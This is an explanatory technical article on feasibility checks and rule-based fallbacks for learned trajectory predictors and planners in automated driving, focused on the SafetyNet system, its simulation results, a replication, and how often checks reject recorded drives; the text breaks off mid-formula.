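# Feasibility Checks and Fallbacks for Learned Trajectory Predictors

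## What does a trajectory predictor do, and how can its output be infeasible?

A trajectory predictor is the part of an automated driving system that predicts where a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Its input comes from perception, the software that detects and tracks objects around the car. Engineers first wrote predictors by hand, using equations of motion and rules about lanes. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic later came to dominate the public accuracy benchmarks, as Song, Luan and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning*. Learned predictors are accurate on average, but they sometimes output a path that no car could drive, that crosses a kerb, or that runs through another vehicle.

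The driving system that Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) describe in *SafetyNet* has a typical set of inputs. Its network receives:

- the current and past poses (position and heading) of the car itself, and its size
- the same for every road user in view, with a label such as vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian
- a detailed map with lanes, crosswalks and stop lines
- the state of the traffic lights, and obstacles such as construction zones
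- the route that the car should follow.

A network that predicts other road users gets much the same inputs, except the route, because the system isn't given their destinations.

Training needs no human labelling, because the later part of each recording shows what the network should predict from the earlier part. Each scenario in the forecasting part of *Argoverse 2*, a dataset by Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), contains 11 seconds of traffic sampled ten times a second. The network receives the first 5 seconds and must predict the remaining 6.

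The output is a trajectory, a sequence of future states at fixed time steps. In SafetyNet, each state holds position, heading, speed, acceleration, curvature (how sharply the path bends, or one divided by the turning radius) and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes). Many networks output far less, and Song and colleagues observe that most treat road users as points and place no constraints on where the points go. Since a car at a junction may turn or go straight, a network usually gives several candidate futures, each with a probability. The forecasting challenge run by the driving company Waymo calls for six per road user, according to *MotionLM* (2023).

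### Plans and forecasts

Suppose a computer-controlled car, called the ego vehicle, is driving along a two-lane street at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Forty metres ahead, a silver car is waiting at the mouth of a side street. The system needs two trajectories: a forecast for the silver car, which may pull out or stay where it is, and a plan for the ego vehicle, which may keep its speed or slow down.

The ego vehicle's plan and its forecast of other road users look alike, and engineers often train them the same way. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) point out in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that most learned planners learn by predicting what the human driver of the recording car did next. But the ego vehicle will try to drive its plan. The controller cannot follow an impossible plan, and a plan that crosses the kerb may take the car over it. A bad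 forecast does harm by affecting the plan. If the forecast shows the silver car leaping across the street in half a second, the ego vehicle brakes unnecessarily, and if the forecast shows it moving backwards through a hedge, the ego vehicle may fail to brake when it should. Song and colleagues also warn of the "freezing robot problem", in which a planner faces so much uncertainty about others that it stops moving.

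The two cases also differ in what makes a good replacement. Any drivable and safe plan is acceptable for the ego vehicle, even if a human would have driven differently. A replacement forecast for the silver car can be drivable and still wrong, so it is useful only to the extent that it comes close to what the car actually does.

### Measuring the distance to what happened

The standard measures compare predicted positions with recorded ones. Average displacement error (ADE) is the straight-line distance between the predicted and recorded positions, averaged over all time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last time step.

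Say the silver car has pulled out and now drives straight down the street at 10 m/s. With x along the street and y across it, in metres:

| Time | Recorded position | Predicted position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 1 m |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (20, 2) | 2 m |
| 3 s | (30, 0) | (27, 4) | 5 m |

The ADE is (1 + 2 + 5) / 3 ≈ 2.67 m and the FDE is 5 m.

With six candidates, benchmarks usually score only the best one and report the results as minADE6 and minFDE6, but they differ in how they define "best". A second candidate that runs 4 m to the side of the true path at every step has an ADE and an FDE of 4 m. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng et al., 2021), which introduced Waymo's dataset, takes the minimum of each measure separately. With both candidates, minADE is therefore 2.67 m, from the first, and minFDE is 4 m,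 from the second. *RESET* (2023), which uses Argoverse 2, takes both scores from the candidate whose endpoint is closest to the true one, so both are 4 m.

Either way, the choice relies on hindsight. Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, tested a forecasting network called HPTR on Argoverse 2. Its minADE6 was 0.88 m, but the error of its single most probable forecast was 2.24 m. The corresponding endpoint errors were 1.71 m and 5.60 m. A planner can hedge against six forecasts of the silver car, but the ego vehicle can drive only one plan, so a best-of-six score is of little use for judging plans.

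### Ways to be infeasible

Some predicted trajectories violate the laws of motion. *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Girase, Hoang et al., 2021) derives limits from the acceleration and turning radius of a standard mid-size SUV. The table lists each limit with a made-up example of a violation.

| Quantity | Limit | A trajectory that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration along the path | −12 to +8 m/s² | Speed rises from 10 to 15 m/s in half a second: 10 m/s² |
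| Curvature | 0.3 per metre (radius 3.3 m) | Heading turns by 30° within 1 m of travel: 0.52 per metre (radius 1.9 m) |
| Acceleration towards the inside of a bend | 10 m/s² | A bend of 10 m radius at 15 m/s: 22.5 m/s² |
| Sideways speed | 1 m/s | A car moves at 10 m/s with its nose 10° off the direction of travel: 1.7 m/s |

The limit on sideways speed catches a failure that displacement error cannot detect. Girase and colleagues sketch a forecast whose positions match the recording exactly, giving it zero displacement error, but whose headings would be impossible for a vehicle following those positions.

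The exact limits depend on the vehicle and the purpose. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) gives a midsize sedan a minimum turning radius of about 3 m, slightly smaller than the SUV figure. Vitelli and colleagues took their bounds from tests of their own car, then usually tightened the jerk and acceleration bounds for passenger comfort, so a plan can fail their check even if the car could drive it.

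Other trajectories are physically possible but leave the road. The vehicle's width matters here, because part of a car can be off the road even when every predicted point is on it. For example, if a car is 1.8 m wide and its centre passes 0.6 m from the kerb, 0.3 m of the car is over the kerb. Learned planners still make much cruder errors. *FeasibleFlow* (2026) shows a recent planner, MeanFuser, crossing the edge of the drivable area where the road bends, and *FeaXDrive* (2026) shows its own baseline turning too sharply and leaving the drivable area. Both papers use scenes selected to demonstrate a new method, so they show that such failures still occur, but not how often.

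A trajectory can also break a traffic rule, for instance by running a red light or ignoring a right of way, or it can end in a collision. Software usually tests for collisions by drawing a box around each vehicle at each time step and checking whether the boxes overlap. When the trajectory is a plan, the other vehicles' boxes come from forecasts, so the test is only as reliable as those forecasts. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own run-time conditions.

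Plans and forecasts must both obey the laws of motion, but other constraints don't apply to them equally. Human drivers run red lights, mount kerbs and hit each other. A plan that ignores a right of way should be rejected, but a forecast that another car will pull out without the right of way may be the most important one the system produces. Benchmark designers have faced a similar problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans by rules, waives the penalty for a broken rule if the human driver in the recording also broke it.

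### Why distance losses permit all this

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. For trajectory predictors, the main part of the loss is some form of distance between predicted and recorded positions, summed over the time steps. Acceleration and curvature depend on how neighbouring points relate to each other, but this sum measures each point separately and has no term for those relations.

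A car travelling at a steady 10 m/s moves 1 m in each tenth of a second. If a network predicts its path perfectly over 6 seconds, except that one of the 60 points is 10 cm too far forward, the ADE is under 2 mm. But the speed implied by the points now goes from 10 to 11 to 9 and back to 10 m/s, which requires accelerations of +10, −20 and +10 m/s², all outside the limits for the SUV. A smooth, drivable path 20 cm to the side of the recorded one has about 100 times the ADE, so a loss based only on distance ranks it below the jagged path.

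When a predictor outputs several candidates, the usual training method constrains them even less. Abouelazm and colleagues, like many others, apply the distance loss only to the candidate closest to the recording, so in that scene the loss does not train the other candidates to be drivable or to stay on the road.

Infeasible output can also come from the recordings a predictor learns from. Tracking software estimates the positions of other vehicles from sensor data, and the estimates jitter. Abouelazm and colleagues found many infeasible trajectories among the recorded ones in Argoverse 2 and attribute HPTR's infeasible output to its copying this noise. That can only be part of the explanation, because Girase and colleagues made sure that no recorded trajectory in their data broke their limits, and a network trained on that data with no built-in limits still broke the curvature limit in most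 of its forecasts.

Similarly, the network receives the map as an input, but nothing forces its forecasts to stay on the road. It learns to keep them there because recorded drivers mostly stayed on the road. This tendency can fail under distribution shift, when the situations met in use differ from those in the training data. When Abouelazm and colleagues bent the roads in their test scenes into unfamiliar but drivable shapes, most of HPTR's forecasts left the road.

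Engineers can add penalties to the loss, as Vitelli and colleagues do for large values of curvature and jerk. Penalties make violations rarer but don't rule them out, because a slightly infeasible trajectory can still have a lower total loss if it is slightly more accurate.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Testing a predictor by its displacement error also hides problems. An open-loop test compares a predicted trajectory with a recording, and the prediction doesn't affect the scene. In a closed-loop test, usually run in simulation, the ego vehicle drives its own plans and must continue from wherever they take it. The other cars either replay their recorded paths or react to the ego vehicle.

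Dauner and colleagues ran both kinds of test on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, and scored planners from 0 to 100. A simple learned planner scored 86 in open loop and 50 to 54 in closed loop. The Intelligent Driver Model, a handcrafted, more than twenty-year-old rule for following the car ahead, scored 38 in open loop and 76 to 77 in closed loop. In one scene, the rule stayed safely on the road but took a different lane from the human driver, which gave it a poor open-loop score. The learned planner took the human's lane, but its small errors accumulated until it drifted off the road.

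Later evidence mostly supports this, with some qualifications. Wang and colleagues collected published results for seven planners and found no significant correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving), but seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate link. Over eight planners, NAVSIM's open-loop score, which accounts for collisions, road departures and progress, correlated much more closely with closed-loop results, at 0.90. *ContinualDrive* (2026) followed planners through successive rounds of retraining. In one case, displacement error improved by about 1.5 m while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454, although the two measures ranked twelve runs of that planner in a similar order (0.77). Displacement error therefore carries some information about driving,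 but a lower error doesn't guarantee that a new planner drives better than the old one.

The open-loop comparison is more natural for forecasts, since the system's predictions don't affect what the silver car does, at least until the ego vehicle's reaction influences it. Displacement error remains the main metric for forecasts, and it doesn't detect the jagged path described above.

### Check, then replace

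If neither training nor the usual score keeps infeasible trajectories out, a system can test each trajectory as it is produced. A feasibility check compares the trajectory with fixed limits on motion, road position, traffic rules and collision risk. If the trajectory passes, the system uses it unchanged. If it fails, the system uses a fallback instead. SafetyNet, for example, chooses the handcrafted candidate most similar to the rejected plan among those that pass the check. Choosing a good replacement is harder than detecting a bad trajectory. A handcrafted fallback is sensible for the ego vehicle, because simple rules can drive well. It is much less clear that it suits the silver car, because a handcrafted path can satisfy every limit and still be nothing like what the driver does. Abouelazm and colleagues say that rule-based fallbacks often do worse than learned predictions, and in *TPK*,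 Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) say the same of SafetyNet's fallback. Both papers come from the same Karlsruhe research group and make the claim in their reviews of earlier work.

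## How does SafetyNet check and replace a trajectory, and what did it achieve?

SafetyNet is a planning system from the Level 5 self-driving division of Woven Planet, a Toyota company. A neural network proposes a plan for the ego vehicle, and a short list of rules, which the paper calls the fallback layer, tests it. If the plan fails the test, a handcrafted plan replaces it. Vitelli and colleagues divided the work this way because good driving is much harder to specify than bad driving. A formula that trades off comfort, safety and progress the way people do is very difficult to get right, and engineers have to retune it for each new area. Rules against hitting anything or turning more sharply than the steering allows take far less work to write.

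SafetyNet checks only plans. Its fallback layer looks for collisions using forecasts of other road users, which come from a separate prediction module. The paper does not describe any test of these forecasts.

### The learned planner

The network receives each lane, crosswalk and road user as a set of points or poses. A small network called a PointNet, designed for unordered sets of points, condenses each set into a list of numbers. A Transformer then relates these lists to one another, so that the plan can depend on how a crosswalk, a pedestrian and a turning bus are arranged. Three more layers turn the result into a jerk and a curvature for each future time step.

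These two numbers act somewhat like a pedal and a steering wheel. A kinematic decoder, which has nothing to learn, converts them into a path. It uses the unicycle model, which treats the car as a single point that always moves in the direction it faces. If v is speed, θ heading, k curvature, a acceleration, j jerk and Δt the time step, then in each step:

- the position changes by v·cos θ·Δt along the x axis and v·sin θ·Δt along the y axis
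- the heading changes by k·v·Δt
- the speed changes by a·Δt
- the acceleration changes by j·Δt.

Suppose a car is travelling along the x axis at a steady 10 m/s and the time step is 0.1 s. The network outputs a curvature of 0.02 per metre (a bend of 50 m radius) and a jerk of −2 m/s³. After one step the car has moved 1 m, its heading has turned by 0.02 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.02 radians (1.1°), and its acceleration is −0.2 m/s². After two steps it is 2 cm to the side of its original line and its speed is 9.98 m/s. The decoder also reduces the controls whenever they would exceed a maximum for jerk, acceleration, curvature or steering angle.

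This prevents some of the failures described earlier. The headings can't contradict the positions, because the decoder calculates the positions from the headings. A single point can't jump forward by 10 cm either, since position changes only through speed, and speed only through acceleration.

Vitelli and colleagues trained the network to imitate 300 hours of expert driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The loss adds the absolute differences between planned and recorded poses to the penalties on jerk and curvature. They also shifted the car's pose artificially in the training data so that the network would learn to recover from small deviations from the recorded path. This helps against distribution shift, but it had a side effect at junctions, described below.

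The network outputs only one plan. Pini, Kumar and Perone, from the same company, later described a weakness of such planners in *Woven Planet at NeurIPS Workshop on Machine Learning for Autonomous Driving*. If a small obstacle can be passed on either side, the network may average the two options and steer into the obstacle. The kinematic decoder does not prevent this, because a car can physically follow a path straight into an obstacle.

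### What the fallback layer tests

The layer labels each plan feasible or infeasible. One violation is enough to reject the whole plan.

| Group | What the layer tests |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | Jerk and acceleration along the path; curvature; curvature rate (how fast the curvature changes); acceleration towards the inside of a bend; steering jerk (curvature rate times speed) |
| Legality | Running a stop sign; running a red light; violating a right of way; leaving the drivable surface |
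| Collision | Overlap with the forecast positions of other road users; distance along the road; time to collision; time headway |

The steering jerk test is needed because every state in a plan could look drivable while the change from one state to the next is too sudden. Suppose a plan goes from straight ahead to a bend of 20 m radius within 0.1 s at 10 m/s. The curvature rises from 0 to 0.05 per metre, well inside the SUV's limit of 0.3, and the acceleration towards the inside of the bend is 5 m/s², half the limit. But on a car with 2.8 m between its axles, the front wheels would have to turn by about 8° in that 0.1 s. The curvature rate is 0.5 per metre per second and the steering jerk is 5 per second squared.

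The layer finds collisions by drawing the forecasts and the ego vehicle's planned poses onto a grid and looking for overlaps. It also tests for plans that come too close without touching. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, and time headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed. If the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s with a 15 m gap to a car doing 6 m/s, the time to collision is 15 / 4 = 3.75 s and the headway is 1.5 s. If both cars drive at 10 m/s, the gap isn't closing, so time to collision is undefined, but the headway is still 1.5 s. A check needs both measures because time to collision can miss tailgating, which is dangerous only if the car ahead brakes.

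The paper gives none of the limits used in its dynamics and collision tests. Anyone reproducing the system would need them, because they determine how often the fallback takes over.

The legality tests also let engineers enforce a particular behaviour before the network has learned it. In Woven Planet's own description of the deployed system, *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Niendorf and Agon, 2021), the rules make the car stop at least a minimum distance from a red light if the learned planner would stop too close. Niendorf and Agon present the rules as a way to speed up development while the network improves.

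### Where the replacement comes from

When a plan fails, the system generates a set of candidate trajectories that follow the lane and either keep a speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, or make an emergency stop.

The generator builds on a 2012 method by Moritz Werling and others. Like the earlier version in *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios in a Frenet Frame* (Werling, Kammel and colleagues, 2010), the method describes the car's position by its distance along the lane's centre line and its sideways offset from that line. This splits a two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones.

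For sideways movement, the method starts from the car's current offset, sideways speed and sideways acceleration. It picks an end offset and a duration, and requires the car to finish parallel to the lane. A fifth-degree polynomial connects the start to the end with the smallest integral of squared jerk over time. Varying the end offset and duration produces a family of curves.

The movement along the lane works the same way, with different end conditions for different tasks:

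- For speed keeping, the car must end near a chosen speed. The end position is free, and a polynomial of degree four is enough.
- For following, the car must end at a set distance behind the vehicle ahead. The distance is a constant plus a time gap multiplied by that vehicle's speed. With a constant of 2 m, a gap of 1.5 s and a leader driving at 8 m/s, it comes to 14 m.
- For stopping, the car must end at a fixed point with zero speed.

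The method then combines every sideways curve with every lengthwise one. Ten sideways curves and twenty lengthwise ones give 200 candidates, all smooth by construction. Werling and colleagues discard candidates that collide or have excessive acceleration or curvature. From the rest, they choose the one with the lowest penalty under a formula that weighs jerk, duration and distance from the target.

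SafetyNet replaces this last step. It runs each candidate through the same checks as the learned plan and, from those that pass, picks the one closest to the rejected plan, to change the network's decision as little as possible. In the paper's notation, the chosen trajectory τ is the τⁱ that minimises ‖τ̄ − τⁱ‖₂, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the learned plan τ̄ and a candidate τⁱ, each written as a list of numbers.

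### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The ego vehicle is driving along the street at 10 m/s, and the silver car is forecast to pull out ahead of it and move off slowly. To keep clear of the silver car, the ego vehicle must be no more than 31 m along the street after 4 s. The learned plan slows the ego vehicle a little but ends at 37 m, so the check rejects it. The table gives each trajectory's distance along the street in metres.

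| Trajectory | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Passes? | Distance from learned plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned plan | 10 | 20 | 29 | 37 | No | – |
| Speed keeping | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | No | 3.2 |
| Distance keeping | 9.5 | 18 | 25 | 30 | Yes | 8.3 |
| Emergency stop | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Yes | 34.6 |

The distance-keeping candidate differs from the learned plan by 0.5, 2, 4 and 7 m at the four time steps. The squares of these differences add up to 69.25, and the square root of that is 8.3. Speed keeping is closer to the learned plan, at 3.2, but it runs into the silver car and is out of the running. SafetyNet would therefore choose distance keeping. (The example compares positions only. The paper doesn't specify whether speed and heading also count towards the distance, or with what weights.)

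Choosing the nearest candidate avoids an emergency stop when gentle braking is enough. But when the learned plan is too fast, the nearest acceptable candidate tends to be one that only just passes, so a small error in the forecast can matter a lot. Suppose the generator had offered another distance-keeping plan, at 9, 16, 21 and 25 m. It would leave 5 m more room behind the silver car, but its distance from the learned plan is 15, so it would not be chosen.

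The paper also doesn't explain what the car does when no candidate passes. This could happen if a cyclist swerves into the lane 5 m ahead of a car driving at 10 m/s. Even braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 6.25 m to stop, so every candidate that stays in the lane, including the emergency stop, ends in a predicted collision. Braking would still be sensible, because a slower impact does less harm. *Mosaic* (2026), which combines a learned planner with a rule-based one, explicitly falls back on an emergency stop when both plans fail, and exempts that stop from its checks.

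### What the fallback changed in simulation

Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in closed loop on 80 hours of recordings they had set aside, cut into 25-second scenes. The simulation included the motion controller and a vehicle model calibrated on the real car. Other road users followed their recorded paths but could brake to avoid a collision. This prevented many artificial crashes, such as a recorded car driving into the back of an ego vehicle that had slowed down. But the other cars never swerved, changed lanes or gave up a turn in response to the ego vehicle.

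The table gives the number of events per 1,000 simulated miles, with the network trained on all 300 hours.

| Event | What counts | Learned planner alone | With fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Less than 5 cm from a road user, a static obstacle or the road boundary | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close call | No collision, but less than 25 cm from a road user, a time to collision under 1.5 s or a headway under 1 s | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
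| Discomfort braking | Jerk below −5 m/s³ | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness | More than 5 m/s slower than the recorded car, and behind it | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |
| Deviation from route | More than 10 m from the centre line of the route | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The paper counts coming within 5 cm of a kerb as a collision, so the term covers much more than crashes. The learned planner tended to cut corners, so some of its 91.5 collisions per 1,000 miles probably involved kerbs. The paper doesn't break the figure down.

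The paper gives no mileage either, but it can be worked out from the rates, because each must be a whole number of events divided by the same number of miles. With the fallback, 4 collisions, 39 close calls, 21 harsh brakings and 240 cases of passiveness over 866.4 miles reproduce all four rates to the last digit. No other number of collisions below eight does. Eight would fit if the other counts and the mileage also doubled, but the car would then have averaged 22 mph over the 80 hours. That is implausibly fast, given that an earlier fleet from the same division averaged 14.6 mph in Palo Alto (26,344 km in 1,118 hours), based on figures in *One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

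The rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles is probably based on only four collisions, so the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 11.8 (95% confidence interval). The benefit is still clear, because even at the top of that range the fallback would have removed 87% of the collisions instead of 95%.

The same calculation for the learned planner alone gives 86 collisions over about 940 miles. If both versions drove the same 80 hours of scenes, the one with the fallback covered about 8% less distance. Vitelli and colleagues don't report this figure, but it is consistent with the increase in passiveness, which they consider necessary to reduce collisions. Later systems have tried to make that increase smaller.

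Discomfort braking fell by 92%, which is surprising because a layer that can order emergency stops might be expected to cause more harsh braking. A likely reason is that the checks include comfort limits on jerk and acceleration, so the layer rejects a harsh plan even when nothing is in the way and replaces it with one of the smooth polynomials. If so, the fallback was partly smoothing out a jerky planner in this experiment.

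### How much the training data mattered

Vitelli and colleagues also trained versions of the network on 5, 50 and 150 hours. Without the fallback, versions with less than 50 hours of data drove erratically. They collided far more often, left the route, and sometimes didn't move at all. More data improved most measures, although collisions fell only slowly. Passiveness stopped improving at some point, which the team attributes to causal confusion, where a network mistakes something that goes along with an action for its cause. (A typical example in driving is a network that learns to stay put because the car was already standing still.)

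With the fallback switched on, collisions stayed close to zero however little data the network was trained on. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that the layer makes it possible to put even immature planners on the road, which speeds up development. But the same result shows that the collision rate of the whole system is a poor measure of the network's quality. If a poor planner fails most of its checks, the car mostly follows the handcrafted candidates. The paper doesn't report how much of the driving the fallback did for the smaller training sets, so it is unclear how much those networks contributed to the low collision rate.

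The open-loop results show a similar levelling off. The numbers are average displacement errors in metres.

| Training data | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 2.52 |
| 50 hours | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.53 |
| 150 hours | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.22 |
| 300 hours | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 1.18 |

Doubling the data from 150 to 300 hours reduced the error at 4 s by only 4 cm. All these figures are for the learned planner. The paper reports no displacement error for the handcrafted replacements, so it neither supports nor refutes later authors' claim that its fallback is inaccurate. The selection rule doesn't show whether the fallback is accurate either, since the candidate closest to a rejected plan may still be far from what the human driver did.

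### A second implementation with different results

About a year later, another team at Woven Planet built their own version of SafetyNet as a baseline for a new planner, described in *Safe Real-World Autonomous Driving by Learning to Predict and Plan* (Pini, Perone and colleagues, 2022). They had no access to the original code and describe their version as "inspired by SafetyNet". They simulated about 580 miles of driving. The table shows events per 1,000 miles, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

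| Event | Learned planner alone | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | 71 (52–97) | 42 (28–63) |
| Close call | 116 (91–148) | 75 (55–101) |
| Discomfort braking | 45 (31–67) | 284 (243–331) |
| Passiveness | 85 (64–113) | 737 (670–810) |

Close calls fell by about a third, much as in the original system, but every other result looks worse. Contacts fell by 41%, compared with 95% for the original. Passiveness rose almost ninefold, and discomfort braking rose sixfold, whereas the original cut it by 92%.

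Part of the gap in collisions probably comes from the definition. Pini and colleagues count contacts with road users and static obstacles, but their definition doesn't mention road boundaries. A check for leaving the drivable surface can prevent many kerb contacts that their count would not include. Their learned planner also braked much more smoothly than the original, with 45 harsh brakings per 1,000 miles against 312.8. A smooth planner gains little from comfort limits, so the fallback's own sudden stops make up more of the total. This is an inference from the two tables, and neither team tested it.

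These researchers had a reason to find fault with the fallback, since their paper proposes a planner that works without one, and they may have tuned their copy less carefully than the original team did. Even so, their experiment is the closest thing to a replication within the company, and it suggests that the benefits depend strongly on the planner, the limits and the candidates. Collisions or contacts fell in both experiments, but comfort improved in only one.

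Pini and colleagues also found that simulated collisions can be artefacts. When they replayed the recorded human driving in a simpler simulator, without any planner, they still counted close to 100 events per 1,000 miles, including contacts, close calls and departures from the route. Errors in the recorded positions can make the boxes around vehicles overlap even when the vehicles never touched. Collision rates are therefore hard to compare across simulators or across methods of filtering such errors, and they should not be read as forecasts of crashes on the road.

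### Why plans failed the check

In the original simulations, the main reasons for using the fallback were:

- leaving the drivable surface
- contact with the forecast position of another road user
- too small a gap to another road user
- excessive steering jerk
- contact with a static obstacle.

Four of these five tests have nothing to do with whether a car could drive the path. The kinematic decoder guarantees a certain kind of smoothness, but it has no information about kerbs or buses. The fifth tests for excessive steering jerk, which probably occurs despite the decoder's limits on motion because none of them restricts how fast the curvature may change. The paper mentions no such limit, and the network outputs a new curvature at every time step, so the steering can jump. A decoder with more limits might have made this test redundant, but the other four would still be needed.

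Vitelli and colleagues reviewed the failed plans by hand and traced several to specific weaknesses of the network. It took corners too tightly. It also treated large vehicles as if they were about the size of ordinary cars, which in one scene would have led to a collision with a bus. Near traffic lights, it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic, which the team attributes to the artificial shifts of the car's pose during training. These shifts made the planner more robust in general but worse at junctions, and the right-of-way check caught the resulting mistakes.

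Better training data can fix some of these weaknesses. Niendorf and Agon report that early versions of the planner crossed the inner lane boundary in turns and left the road. The engineers suspected that the training data contained too few turns, and after they added more, the car stayed centred in its lane. The fallback layer is useful until such weaknesses are fixed, and each rejected plan helps show what the network still has to learn.

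### A failure that the layer did not prevent

SafetyNet did not correct a small proportion of the learned planner's mistakes. In one simulated case from the paper, the ego vehicle was driving close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The check called for a fallback, but the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable sideways distance from the oncoming vehicle.

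Vitelli and colleagues give two reasons. The layer had no limit on how close the ego vehicle could come to a lane boundary, so it had accepted the plans that took it near the line. The layer also didn't fully account for uncertainty in the forecasts. As long as the oncoming vehicle was predicted to continue as before, the layer detected no conflict.

Adding a minimum distance from the lane boundary would fix this case but not the general problem. The layer checks whether each plan, taken separately, is acceptable given the current forecast. It doesn't check whether a good fallback will still be available a moment later if that forecast is wrong. A car can therefore pass a series of checks and still end up where every candidate plan is poor. The paper refers to safety and legality guarantees, but these hold only in the loose sense that the system never executes a plan that fails its checks.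 A guarantee against collisions needs further conditions, which formal methods specify.

### The San Francisco test

Vitelli and colleagues then tested the system on more than 150 miles of public roads in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. The car followed lanes, merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The paper shows scenes of the last three in which the learned planner acted without help from the fallback.

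The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulations' average speed of roughly 11 mph, 150 miles take between 13 and 14 hours, so the handcrafted plans would have driven the car for about an hour. The learned planner's plans passed the checks the other 92% of the time, which Vitelli and colleagues take as confirmation that it drives safely most of the time. However, a plan can pass the checks and still be bad, as the failure near the dividing line demonstrates. Some of the plans that failed may also have been harmless, because a plan that brakes slightly too hard for comfort counts towards the 7.9% just like one that runs a red light.

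The paper doesn't say whether this test had any collisions or interventions by the safety drivers. Even if there were none, 150 miles are too few to prove much. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, one would expect 0.0046 × 150 ≈ 0.7 collisions, and there would be a 50% chance of seeing none. At 95% confidence, 150 miles without a collision would rule out only rates above about 20 per 1,000 miles, which is more than four times the simulated rate. Showing that the true rate is no higher than 4.6 would take about 650 miles without a collision, and that would still be a very high rate for actual crashes.

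A collision-free run would be stronger evidence when compared with the unprotected planner's rate. At 91.5 collisions per 1,000 miles, that planner would be expected to have about 14 in 150 miles. But the safety drivers complicate this comparison too, because their job is to take over before a collision happens. Many of the simulated collisions may also have been close passes by a kerb that nobody would record on the road.

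Niendorf and Agon report that by November 2021 the learned planner, with its layer of rules, had become the default on Woven Planet's vehicles in San Francisco and Palo Alto. They give no collision figures, but they say some of the safety-critical events the engineers want to predict may happen only once in several thousand miles or more. That distance is at least twenty times the minimum length of the published road test.

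## How often does a check reject a sound trajectory or pass a bad one?

The fallback drove Woven Planet's car 7.9% of the time in San Francisco, but this figure doesn't show how many of the rejected plans were bad. A feasibility check raises a false alarm when it rejects a sound trajectory, which the system then replaces with a handcrafted one that may be worse. The check misses when it passes a bad trajectory, which the system then uses. Stricter limits generally cause more false alarms but fewer misses.

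One way to look for false alarms is to run the check on recordings of real vehicles. The vehicles actually drove those paths, so rejecting one as impossible is a mistake about the drive, even if the recorded data describe impossible motion.

### Recorded drives that fail

Two of the papers discussed earlier did this with Argoverse 2. Both count a trajectory as feasible only if the vehicle's acceleration stays between −8 and 8 m/s² and its curvature stays within 0.3 per metre at every time step. The table gives the share of trajectories that fail, except in the last row, which gives the share of single time steps that fail.

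| Test failed | Recordings, Abouelazm and colleagues | Recordings, Baden and colleagues | HPTR forecasts, Abouelazm and colleagues | HPTR forecasts, Baden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 11.9% | 11.0% | 60.5% | 56.0% |
| Curvature | 25.2% | 23.6% | 37.2% | 42.0% |
| Either | 28.9% | 27.0% | 89.1% | 88.0% |
| Either, single steps | 10.0% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 17.0% |

A forecast that matched the recording perfectly would therefore fail this check in more than a quarter of cases. HPTR's forecasts fail about three times as often as the recordings, so the network does account for some of the failures. But a system that applied these limits to HPTR would reject almost nine forecasts in ten and use its fallback instead.

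The small gap between 28.9% and 27.0% probably comes from pedestrians. Baden and colleagues include all types of road user whose motion is to be predicted in Argoverse 2, of which 92% are vehicles, 6% pedestrians and 2% cyclists. They set no curvature limit for pedestrians, who can turn on the spot, and recorded pedestrians rarely break the other limits. Abouelazm and colleagues leave pedestrians and cyclists to future work. If 28.9% of vehicles fail and no pedestrians do, vehicles contribute 0.92 × 28.9 ≈ 26.6 percentage points to the overall rate, and cyclists could easily account for the other 0.4. Neither paper makes this comparison, but the same arithmetic roughly fits the separate rates for acceleration and curvature.

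The HPTR figures also depend on how the network was trained, not just on its design. Baden and colleagues found that 87.7% of forecasts from the official version were infeasible, compared with 99.6% from a copy that they trained for less time and with a different loss.

### How 5 cm of noise becomes 12 m/s²

Tiny errors in position can produce very large errors in acceleration. Suppose a tracker reports the positions x₀, x₁ and x₂ of a car at intervals of Δt = 0.1 s. The acceleration at the middle point is

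(x₀ − 2x₁ + x₂) / Δt².

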